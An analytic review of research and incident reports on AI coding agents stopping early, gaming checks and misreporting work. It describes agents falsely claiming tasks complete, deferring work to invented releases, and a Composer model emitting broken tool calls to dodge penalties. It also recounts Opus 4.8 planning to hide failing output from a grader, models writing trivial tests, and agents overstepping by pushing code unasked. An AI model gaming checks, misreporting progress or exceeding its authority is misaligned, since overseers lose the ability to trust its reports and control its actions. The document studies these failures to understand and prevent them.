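When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. This suggests it had the information it needed to write an honest closing message. But the question itself may have prompted the admission. Greenblatt notes elsewhere in the essay that a request to look for issues sometimes makes the model assume there must be one. Asking the same question of agents that had finished their tasks would show how reliable the admissions are.

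When a specification is loose, an agent and its user can honestly disagree about what counts as finished. Greenblatt has also seen agents stop when the stopping condition was explicit. They checked the condition, found that it wasn't met, and stopped anyway, giving an excuse that made no sense or clearly violated the instructions. These agents stopped after a stretch without progress, and those that Greenblatt made continue got further. In some of these tasks, the agent only had to improve a number it could easily measure. Because the agents had correctly found that the condition wasn't met, misjudged completion can't explain why they stopped, which makes these cases the most telling in the account. Greenblatt doesn't say how many there were.

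### Excuses, checklists and write-ups

Greenblatt tried several ways to keep the agents working. Written instructions to overcome the bias toward stopping often had no effect. An exit checklist helped somewhat, and a second agent that reviewed the work helped more. But when the reviewer found something missing, the first agent would call it future work or a documented limitation, or cite time constraints that didn't exist. The first agent responded much better to even a hint from a human.

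The next step was a stop hook, a script that runs when an agent tries to end its run and can make it continue. The agent could stop only by writing a fixed statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and the whole checklist. It sometimes wrote this when it wasn't true. Giving the agent a budget also backfired, because the agent treated the budget as a reason to stop.

According to the Redwood Research essay, the set-up that eventually worked fairly well included a planning agent, which split the project into smaller tasks and added a new one whenever something was missing. The set-up also made the work slower and more bloated. The most thorough checklist did more harm than good with Opus 4.6 because the model spent too long on it unproductively, but without a thorough one it often skipped parts of the task. Greenblatt found no prompt that reliably produced something in between. Instructions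 can therefore make Opus 4.6 stop too early or too late.

In projects with many agents, a false report can keep misleading agents after the run that produced it has ended. Greenblatt describes agents that finished their own part and wrote in the shared notes that the whole project was complete and in great shape. Later agents accepted this, sometimes despite evidence to the contrary. Greenblatt doesn't know why agents don't get equally stuck on the belief that much more work is needed. One possible reason is that a note about missing work leads some agent to do the work, which makes the note out of date, while a note that everything is finished prompts no work and so stays in place. If so, the shared notes would end up too optimistic even if agents made honest mistakes in both directions.

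### How far the account reaches

Greenblatt notes that the tasks were unusually hard, large and difficult to check, which probably made the problem more common and more visible. Greenblatt expects people doing ordinary software work in close contact with the agent to see much less of it. The essay is mostly about Anthropic's models, and some people told Greenblatt that Codex was less prone to sloppiness and overselling.

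The comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is also imprecise, because Greenblatt's own work changed around the time Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often. Greenblatt attributes most of this improvement to its larger context window, since Opus 4.5 had often stopped just before running out of context.

Another user of the same models, a developer who works on AI weather forecasting, has noticed the opposite habit of doing more than was asked. The developer asked Opus 4.6 for a script and mentioned planning to run it on another machine, but the agent started looking for a free graphics processor to run the script itself. Another time, the developer told a chat bot running on the model "bye for now I'm busy", and the bot took that as permission to run the analysis it had just proposed. A colleague's agent, apparently running on Opus 4.5, found that a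 software library lacked a feature. It copied the library, pushed a change to the main branch and reinstalled it, all without asking.

The developer concedes that the first two messages could have been clearer. The suggested explanation, which is a guess, is that early agents gave up too easily and developers then trained their models hard against this. The incidents conflict less with Greenblatt's than they seem to, because these agents were taking small next steps in work that people were following, whereas Greenblatt's stopped late in long jobs. An agent may be too quick both to take the next step and to decide that a long project is finished.

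### An audit of 6,852 sessions

The largest set of numbers from everyday use comes from an audit of Claude Code that Stella Laurenzo filed as a complaint on GitHub in April 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, identifies her as a director in AMD's AI group. The logs belonged to the developer Ben Vanik, who also posted the text and data under the username benvanik, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The logs cover 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1, nearly all from demanding systems programming. Other heavy users complained at about the same time, many of them about ignored instructions and inappropriate shortcuts (Fortune, 2026).

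Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the audit, and ends it by asking Anthropic to give back its ability to think. The model has no special knowledge of why its behavior changed, so its explanations deserve little weight. The counts are more useful because they come from the logs:

| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
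| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These figures show that the agent prepared less and the user stepped in more, but they don't directly measure early stopping. The audit's evidence for early stopping comes from a stop hook that Vanik wrote, which searches the agent's last message for about fifty phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue". If it finds one, it blocks the stop and prompts the agent to keep working. The hook fired 173 times between March 8 and March 25 and, according to the audit, zero times before March 8.

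The 173 firings are not a reliable count of early stops. The audit sorts them into five categories, which add up to only 149. In 73 of those, the agent had disclaimed responsibility for a failure, for instance by calling it an existing issue. Another 40 were requests for permission to continue, and 14 were references to known limitations or future work. Only 22 involved phrases about a good place to stop or a session that had run too long. The script also can't detect whether any work was left, so it would fire on a message that described a finished job and mentioned an "existing bug" elsewhere.

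The script blocked an agent's first attempt to stop but allowed the second. The audit doesn't report what agents did in between, though the logs should contain this. If the agents usually went on to finish something useful, the first attempt came too early.

The zero count before March 8 is also weak evidence. Vanik built the script in response to the behavior and added each phrase after a particular incident, so the script may not have existed for much of the earlier period. Searching the older closing messages for the same phrases would give a fairer baseline, but the audit doesn't mention such a search.

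Heavier use can't explain the jump. Based on the published percentages, the agents made about 109,000 tool calls in the 23 days before March 8 and about 97,000 in the following 16. If the script had been running throughout and the agents had behaved the same way, it should have fired well over a hundred times in the earlier period.

The audit's most dramatic comparison is less sound. It shows requests to the model rising 80-fold from February to March while the number of user prompts stayed level. The February count must be missing most of the traffic, because it lists only 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts, and every prompt needs at least one request.

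### Anthropic's explanation

On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products. The dates matter a good deal for what each change can explain:

| Change | In effect | Overlap with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Most of March |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Final week, after the last stop-hook count |
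| Instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to April 20 | None |

The last change, meant to make Claude more concise, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. One of Anthropic's evaluations later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction. Nolan's article lists the instruction as one of the causes of the laziness Laurenzo found, but it was introduced two weeks after the audit's data ended, so it can't have caused anything in the audit.

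Of the three, only the lower effort setting was in force while the stop hook was counting. It's a plausible cause, since effort controls how much the model reasons, and an agent that reasons less may check less before it stops. If so, the agents became more likely to stop early without any new training or any change to the reward that had shaped the model. Anthropic says only that medium effort did slightly worse on its internal tests and was much faster. It doesn't say whether agents stopped earlier, which it could test by running the same tasks at both settings.

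Even the change to the default effort setting came too late to explain the first part of the decline. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the week after, more than two weeks before that change. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month. On February 9, according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), it also began letting the model decide how long to reason on each turn. The audit doesn't separate the results by model, so its good period may include work by more than one model.

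*Thinking Depth Regression* also recounts how Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, looked at sessions from a user who had already set effort to high. He found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, and that it had been correct on turns with deep reasoning. Anthropic didn't include this among the three causes in its later statement. Vanik's work was also changing, from between one and three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more in early March, across more projects.

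Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were justified but that the models were not the cause. That may be right about the sudden decline in March, but it doesn't account for early stopping in general, because Greenblatt saw the behavior in Opus 4.5, which is not among the models Anthropic lists as affected (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7).

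### Eighty files and a phantom release

Vanik's script catches an agent only if its wording reveals that it is stopping early. The script would miss an agent that reports the job as done. Nolan relates such a case, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described to Fortune. A user gave Claude Code 80 files and asked it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but the user later found that it had opened only 11.

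This is a second-hand anecdote, and Nolan doesn't name the user, the model version or the date. It's also unclear how the user arrived at the number. Agents can read files through search commands or hand them to helper agents, and someone skimming the main log might miss both. If the count is right, though, the gap between what the agent was told to do and what it did is unusually clear, because the instructions covered every file and the agent could easily have opened the other 69.

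A developer writing for O'Reilly describes a slower version of the same problem. The model kept putting work off to a future release that nobody had planned, and the developer spent a month typing variations of "There is no 1.5.7." When asked what it meant by "carry-forward", the model replied that it had been inventing a phantom release to defer work into. Within a day, though, it had again put off work, deferring 11 of the 15 problems found in a code review. Its reply may have been only agreement with an annoyed user.

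### What developers say about their own models

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks. Nolan's example is a request to modify code that didn't exist. When the task was impossible, the mistake was the false report rather than the decision to stop, since more work could not have completed it.

Anthropic has addressed early stopping more directly in its system cards, which describe a model's testing and behavior. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 describes agentic "laziness", in which models stop working on a problem prematurely, give incomplete answers or cut corners. Anthropic trained Haiku to track how much of its context window it had used and says that this, combined with other measures, was effective at limiting laziness, but it gives no figures. Haiku 4.5 still left most of its *BABA-Bench*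 runs incomplete.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, lists "excessive hesitation and early stopping" among the themes in feedback from pilot users. The model often paused to ask unnecessary questions and told users to go to bed, which Anthropic calls a strange recurring issue. None of this was entirely new compared with earlier models. Anthropic adds that some of the feedback does not match its own measurements.

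Those measurements show large gains in honesty. On a test of whether models report truthfully on their own coding work, Opus 4.8 gave dishonest reports about a fifth as often as Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and about a seventeenth as often as Sonnet 4.6. This is compatible with the complaints, because an agent that stops halfway and says so does well on a test of honesty. Opus 4.8 may have improved much more at admitting to unfinished work than at finishing it.

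Anthropic also had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. The review mentions a pattern, prominent in those discussions, of Opus 4.8 stopping early and presenting this as a principled limitation. It refers to evidence from Opus 4.8's internal workings that suggested the model was aware of the shortcut. Such evidence would count against honest misjudgment, but a single sentence in a review written by another model is weak support. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable.

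One incident in the same card is closer to a classical exploit than anything Greenblatt describes. Opus 4.8 was working in a harness that used a language-model grader to keep it from stopping early. The grader read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and, if it found failing tests, sent a message telling the agent to keep working. Opus 4.8 opened the script that produced these messages and decided that the grader was wrong, because some of the failures were weak evidence about the quality of its solution. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough passing output to push the earlier failures out of the 400 kilobytes the grader read.

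Anthropic classes such attempts as very rare and gives only this one detailed example. The agent may have been right about the tests, but it planned to change what the grader could see while leaving the failing tests as they were. The Tetris program's pause also targeted the condition for ending without fixing the underlying problem. However, that program found its loophole by trial, whereas Opus 4.8 read the rule and wrote down a strategy for bypassing it.

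Claude Mythos 5 followed less than two weeks later and was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's behavioral tests. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on its system card, describes six recurring kinds of failure found in 886 sessions of internal use. They include skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Skipped easy checks also appear in two of the Opus 4.8 card's five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. Neither inability nor a shortage of context is a very good explanation for skipping checks this easy.

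In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problems in the Redwood Research essay would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. Greenblatt was more confident of a large reduction in stopping for no good reason than in overselling. The forecast concerns tasks that are as demanding for future models as the essay's tasks were for Opus 4.6, so better results on a fixed set of tasks wouldn't be enough to confirm it. It excludes work that even experts struggle to judge, where Greenblatt thinks similar behavior is very likely to persist.

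## Evidence from training runs that reward can teach stopping

A few developers and researchers have described training runs where they knew the reward, and some changed the reward and recorded how the model then behaved.

### Two loopholes in Composer's training

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how customers respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor deploys a version of the model, converts users' responses into a reward, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new version. Composer twice learned a way to avoid losing reward for its failures.

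The first loophole involved broken tool calls, which the software couldn't run. Cursor originally discarded runs with these calls instead of training on them. Training penalized what Composer did in runs that displeased the user, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by emitting a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, much as the Tetris pause kept the losing piece from landing. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls in training as negative examples.

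Although runs with broken calls were discarded, training probably made such calls more common by making the alternatives less likely. Suppose that on a hard task Composer either makes a valid attempt or emits a broken call, and that valid attempts fail nine times in ten. If success earns +1 and failure −1, valid attempts average −0.8, so training makes them rarer and broken calls more common. On an easy task, valid attempts have a positive average, so broken calls become rarer. This produces the pattern Cursor describes without the model having to learn why broken calls are safe.

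The second loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a bad edit could lower its reward, and Composer could avoid that penalty by not writing the code. It learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and it edited less and less. In this form of early stopping, the agent hands the job back to the user. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized the editing rate.

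An ordinary trade-off between editing and asking would have levelled off by itself. If a bad edit loses as much reward as a good one gains, asking a question is better only when the edit has less than an even chance of being good. But according to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward function meant that "the incentive never reverses". They don't describe the quirk. Training may have compared each edit with the average edit. If edits succeeded 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the time on ten kinds of task, the average would be 55%, and Composer would learn to ask questions instead of editing on the five kinds below it. The average for the other five would be 80%, which would put two more kinds below average. After two more rounds, Composer would edit only when success was certain.

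In both cases, the developers identified the loophole and changed the reward, which makes this better evidence about causes than any count of early stops. But Cursor hasn't published the reward function or how often Composer emitted broken calls before and after the fix, and it shows the fall in editing only as a chart. Jackson and colleagues don't mention a comparison model that kept the old reward. They write that Composer "figured out" the first trick and broke its calls deliberately, but they quote none of the model's reasoning to support this.

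Most of these interactions were also short, with users responding within an hour. Composer learned to avoid penalties for single replies, which is a different problem from abandoning a day-long task.

### A length penalty on correct answers

Neither loophole depended on a penalty for long runs. In early 2026, two researchers tested such a penalty by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 2,400 math problems. They used the multiplying penalty described earlier, which lowers the reward for longer answers only when they are correct. They also trained a copy without the penalty. Accuracy on a 2025 math contest held up, even though the researchers cut the model's output to as little as 15% of its original length.

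They then looked for laziness on tasks unlike the training problems. In one, the model had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with the penalty, this fell to 84%. In half of its wrong answers, the trained model had considered the text a paragraph at a time and found no errors. It chose this method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty seems to have affected its plan as well as its wording.

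Each percentage comes from about 100 runs, so the original model made about six mistakes and the penalized model about 16. About eight of the 16 came from the paragraph method, which accounts for most of the increase. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time, but the researchers examined many behaviors and reported this one as an example. They also compared the penalized model with the original rather than with the copy trained without a penalty, so ordinary math training may have caused some of the drop.

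When the researchers told the penalized model to work step by step, it went back to its original method. It could evidently still do the full check but had become less likely to do so unprompted.

The second test used tasks from Aider's refactoring benchmark. The model had to turn one method of a class into a standalone function and return the complete code. The researchers ran each task 50 times with their most compressed model, which had trained for 160 steps under two strengths of penalty. Its accuracy fell sharply on two tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to the old method's place, but often stopped there, leaving out the methods that followed.

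None of those later methods needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did, the model's performance recovered fully. The model continued when there was still something to work out and stopped when only copying remained. One would expect this from a model that saves effort by omitting long but easy code. Greenblatt, by contrast, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to leave out the parts that were hard to get right. A penalty of this kind may explain abbreviated code better than the missing hard parts.

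The researchers found more shortcuts but nothing that worried them much, and they judged that the model still completed the essential part of the refactoring. On 100 ordinary chat requests, the model was no more likely to give too little information. After training with the penalty, it was also more likely to acknowledge that a hint had determined its answer.

Their view of the refactoring failures is a little generous, because the task asked for complete code. A judge model that read the reasoning also couldn't detect the omissions. But the researchers examined these two tasks because their scores had fallen, so the result can't show how common the problem is. More importantly, a penalty applied only to math answers apparently led the model to leave out code.

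### When penalties do more damage

Harsher length penalties can make a model stop reasoning before it has learned to solve the problem. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, tested a length reward first used for the Kimi models. It scores the attempts at each problem from +0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. A correct answer always receives this score, but a wrong answer receives it only if it is negative. A short wrong answer therefore gets 0, while a long one can lose up to 0.5.

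Yuan and colleagues applied this reward from the start of training on logic puzzles. The outputs quickly became very short, and accuracy became unstable or fell. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a quick failure scores better than a slow one.

Their own version penalizes only correct answers, only for length beyond a tolerance, and only while accuracy is close to its best level so far. Compared with training without a length reward, it reduced average output length during training by 40% and raised accuracy from 79% to 93%. The researchers applied all three restrictions together, so the comparison can't show how much exempting wrong answers helped. Timing also seems to matter. When the researchers added the Kimi reward after ordinary training instead of at the start, accuracy was 82%.

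In the same study, a multiplicative length penalty, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, lowered average accuracy from 79% to 68%. Accuracy fell by 6 percentage points on puzzles about two people and by 19 on puzzles about eight. Yet the penalty was very weak, at 0.05 compared with 0.4 in the spelling experiment. Under its formula, making an answer one standard deviation shorter would justify only about a 1% relative loss of accuracy. The model therefore didn't learn the best trade-off for its reward, probably because it lost the long attempts from which it would have learned to solve the larger puzzles.

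Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, come closest to a controlled test of what happens when the payoff for stopping changes. They trained small models to make decisions, such as whether a company's rules allow a request, and to reason first when unsure. The reward measures how much the reasoning improves the model's stated probabilities, minus 0.0001 for each token beyond a budget. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the researchers varied the budget and also tried removing the penalty:

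| Training | Pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.4% |
| Budget of 512 tokens | 52.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 tokens | 59.2% |
| Budget of 3,072 tokens | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 61.7% |

Each pair consists of two nearly identical questions with different answers, and the model has to get both right. The smallest budget roughly halved the length of the reasoning and lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. A budget of 2,048 tokens lowered average accuracy only slightly, but its effect depended on how long the model had reasoned before. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on questions where the model had used fewer than 512 tokens, and fell by 5.9 points where it had used between 2,048 and 4,095. A developer who looked only at the average could miss that the model had learned to stop too soon on the longest problems.

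In another comparison, on an earlier version of the model, the researchers replaced the quality measure with random noise and kept the length penalty. Almost all of the reasoning still ended within the limit, while more of it exceeded the limit without the penalty. The penalty could therefore teach the model to end its reasoning even when the reward contained no information about the reasoning's quality.

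This was often an improvement, because these models had trouble stopping at all. The version with 9 billion parameters finished its reasoning within the limit 46% of the time before reinforcement learning and 94% of the time afterward. The experiment also concerns reasoning before a single answer, without tools or a long task that the model could abandon.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) compares training results for an agent that judges code over several turns. With a length penalty that was always on, the agent's median run fell from 10 turns to 7 and its success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. These figures can't show whether the agent gave up on cases it could have solved. The paper recommends applying the penalty only in some phases of training, and only to high-scoring runs on problems where at least a quarter of the attempts share the top score.

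### What published recipes charge for

Published methods for training reasoning models often include length penalties. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists several, including a hard cutoff that gives zero reward to any answer over the length limit. According to *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026), developers have used token penalties for agents mainly on simple tasks such as web search. Developers now use them for coding agents too.

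For a commercial coding agent, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually explicit formula for the cost of a run:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted total of the run's tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ control the shape of the curve. The penalty rises more and more slowly as the run gets longer. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, for example, each additional unit adds 1 to the penalty at the start and only 0.1 once $x$ has reached 99. Cursor wants quick answers to easy requests and more thought on hard ones. The curve also gives the agent less reason to quit late in a long run, because each further step adds little to the penalty.

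Cursor doesn't say whether it applies this penalty to failed runs. If it does, the incentive to fail quickly would be limited because Cursor doesn't divide the scores in a group of attempts by their standard deviation. It avoids this division because it can greatly magnify small differences when all attempts are equally correct. In the earlier example of eight failures under a subtracting penalty, omitting the division would reduce the advantage of failing quickly from 1 to 0.2.

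Composer 2's training also penalizes the model for leaving its own to-do items unfinished. This directly discourages early stopping, but the model can avoid the penalty by not writing a list.

Training recipes in research papers differ in which runs they penalize. *FrogNano* (2026) penalizes its coding agent for length only when the agent completes the task, and a failed run earns zero reward at any length. *Long-MDR* (2026) penalizes its research agent for idling, looping and reaching the cap only when the agent fails. This could encourage a struggling agent to submit a weak answer before reaching the cap. But the reward for a valid run can't fall below zero, so an agent that has earned no credit loses no reward by continuing.

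In *MAGE* (2026), agents receive a reward of 10 for a success, −10 for a failure and 0 for an episode without a clear result, with a separate length penalty of at most 1. Without the length penalty, an agent with less than an even chance of winning would have a higher expected reward if it left the game unresolved, where the rules allow it, as in the earlier example of the player who can pause forever.

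| Recipe | What costs reward | Do failed runs pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Tokens, tool calls and turns | Not stated |
| *FrogNano* | Tokens beyond an allowance | No |
| *Beyond the Verdict* | Unusual length compared with other attempts | No |
| *Long-MDR* | Idling, looping and reaching the cap | Only failed runs pay |
| *MAGE* | Responses longer than half the limit | Yes |
| *StartLux-Decision* | Reasoning beyond a budget | Yes |

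Sparing failed runs from a length penalty doesn't remove every bad incentive. *HMPO* (2026) warns that a naive length penalty leads to answers that are too short and wrong. Its formula gives no reward to wrong answers, but it also gives none to correct answers that exceed the length budget. A short guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than an over-budget answer that is certain to be right.

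*ESTAR* (2026) trains the decision to stop more directly. Each time the model proposes to stop reasoning, the training procedure makes it answer and checks the answer. The objective favors the earliest stop that still yields a correct answer. This should discourage stopping too soon, but it requires a known answer, which many long tasks don't have.

### How training can turn a model away from tools

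Since a reply without a tool call usually ends the run, an agent that learns to answer without tools also learns to stop at the first opportunity. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes how training can push agents toward this behavior even when the reward has no term for tool use.

The problem comes from giving every part of a run the same credit. If the final answer is wrong, training discourages all of the run's tool calls, including those that worked. Suppose half of the turns in a group come from correct runs and half from wrong ones, so that each token gets a credit of +1 in correct runs and −1 in wrong runs. If correct runs use 60 tokens per turn on tool calls and wrong runs use 100, the calls lose a net 40 points of credit for every pair of turns, one from a correct run and one from a wrong run.

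Incorrect runs often contain more tool use, because models tend to retry when a call fails. Training then discourages the text of every retry, even one that succeeds. Common ways of averaging over tokens make this worse by giving longer runs more weight. In one analysis, this weighting turned the overall credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

Negative credit didn't always make models stop using tools. In the study's main training run, Qwen2.5-3B kept calling tools about as often as before, but a smaller share of the calls worked, and its accuracy fell below that of a model trained without tools. A smaller model, trained with an existing method called ReTool, did drift toward answering directly while its training accuracy was rising.

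That drift away from tools may have been sensible at first, because before training the smaller model averaged 21% on six math benchmarks but only 5.5% when prompted to use tools. After ReTool training it scored 28.6%, about the same as the 28.3% it reached with ordinary training and no tools. A method that corrected the negative credit and reinforced successful calls reached 33.2%, which suggests that tools were worth learning to use and that a model that gave them up early had little chance to learn how.

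An explicit penalty for tool calls could have a similar effect. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a strong penalty early in training may lead a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. They don't measure this, and their main concern is the opposite problem, models calling tools for trivial sums. They make the penalty larger for easier tasks. With their standard settings, one unneeded call reduces a correct run's reward by 47% if 12 of 16 attempts solve the task, but by only 16% if 4 of 16 do. Models trained this way made 18% to 25% fewer tool calls than models trained with the ordinary method, and scored higher on average.

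### Writing an easier test

An agent can also reduce its work by changing the test that decides whether it has finished. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) created this situation with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model received a programming problem in plain language and first had to write ten test cases. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote the program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed.

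Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but far too simple. For instance, all the tests might have the same expected output, so a trivial program could pass them. The recorded reward was high, but the programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

Farquhar and colleagues compared this with their own method, MONA. It used the same rewards but trained each step only on the reward for that step, so writing an easy test no longer earned credit for the success that followed. With MONA, the recorded reward was lower, but the programs did better on the thorough tests. They repeated each method ten times. Since only the assignment of credit differed, the difference in results is good evidence that the later reward caused the model to weaken its tests.

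Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, which left more room for improvement. They think this affected learning in subtle ways. The model completed both steps, so it didn't stop early, but the result is relevant to stopping because coding agents often write their own tests and treat a pass as a sign that they are done.

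In a second experiment in the paper, an agent could earn more reward by preventing the episode from ending. In a small grid world, the agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 at each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both blocks into the hole. Obstructing the camera was worthwhile as long as the second point took fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that considered only the next reward and received guidance about which moves were useful pushed in one block, as intended.

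Coding models in training have also learned to end test runs early so that the tests count as passed.

### Beliefs about the grader

Reward can teach a model a specific habit, such as making a broken tool call, or it can teach the model to work out what its grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for the second in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI. They used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

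A model trying to please its grader and one trying to help its user behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpful behavior. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each party rewarded or preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the model had no examples to imitate.

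The first tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If the model switches styles to follow the grader, even when users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite, its behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, this dependence grew from early to late checkpoints, while behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on a set of more realistic coding exercises.

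The researchers then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before any fine-tuning on documents. That checkpoint already tended to break the promise, and the belief that the grader rewarded honesty almost eliminated this tendency. A second test, in which a model could falsify a report, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

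The promise test provides some evidence about stopping, although the study wasn't designed to measure it. To keep its promise, a model had to stop with the task unfinished and say so. The late checkpoint was far less likely to do this when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. Reward seeking can therefore push an agent to continue when it should stop. It would lead the agent to stop early only if the agent believed that the grader would accept unfinished work.

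An exploit also doesn't have to involve reward seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. The model could have learned this narrow habit without ever reasoning about its reward. Composer's broken tool calls could have been a similar habit.

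### The missing experiment

No public experiment appears to have varied the reward for stopping in a frontier agent. The experiments with a known length penalty used small models, mostly on math, logic puzzles and short decisions. Cursor changed Composer's reward but did not publish a controlled comparison.

A direct test would be to train several copies of the same agent on long tasks with different rewards. One copy would earn nothing for unfinished work, another would earn partial credit, and a third would also lose reward for longer failed attempts. Researchers would then give all the copies the same new tasks and count how often each stopped when it could still have done more. These tasks would need to include some the agent can't complete, because the reward for failing quickly matters most there.

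Højmark and colleagues' method would allow a second test without another round of reinforcement learning. One copy of an agent would learn from documents saying that its grader reads only the closing message, and another from documents saying that the grader inspects every file. If the first copy left more work undone, its beliefs about the grader would be part of the cause. If both stopped equally early, that would suggest a habit, poor judgment of progress or a failure to absorb the documents. Researchers could check whether the copies had absorbed the documents by asking each what its grader examines.

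## Experiments that take away or check the decision to stop

Researchers can test whether an agent stops too early by removing its stop action without changing the model, which takes fewer resources than retraining the agent under a different reward. If the agent then does better, it had been stopping when it could still have done useful work.

An agent that can't stop also gets more computation and sometimes several fresh attempts. An agent with a 20% chance of solving each task in one attempt would have a 67% chance with five independent attempts and a way to pick out a successful one, even if it never quit early.

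### PaperBench with and without an exit

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (*PaperBench*, 2025) ran the experiment at OpenAI early that year, with models that are now several generations old. Agents had up to 12 hours to reproduce each of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and supply a script that regenerated its results on a fresh machine. The researchers and the papers' authors divided the work into 8,316 requirements, and a language-model judge marked each one as met or not. An agent's score was the weighted share of requirements it met.

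In the basic set-up, an agent could end its run by calling a tool, which the researchers had already recast from "submit" to "end task" to discourage early calls. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still frequently finished early, writing that they were done or had met a problem they couldn't solve. Most of the time, they justified stopping by claiming that their instructions required only a partial reproduction.

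The researchers then built a second version, IterativeAgent, without the tool. Every prompt told the model to take only the next step, and a reply without a tool call brought another message instead of ending the run. They tested three of the models this way:

| Model | Able to end the run | Unable to end it, with step-by-step prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
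| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

Because the tool and the prompts changed together, it is unclear how much of o1's gain came from removing the tool. The prompts clearly mattered, since Starace and colleagues found that asking for one step at a time made early finishing much less likely. The prompts may also have hurt Claude, whose score fell by about five points. Claude had less to gain because it had not been stopping early as the other models had. The researchers suspect that the prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had prevented early stopping without changing the prompts, but they didn't test this.

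Raising o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36 seems to have helped little, since its score rose only from 24.4% to 26.0%. On four papers that people also attempted, o1 made most of its progress in the first hour.

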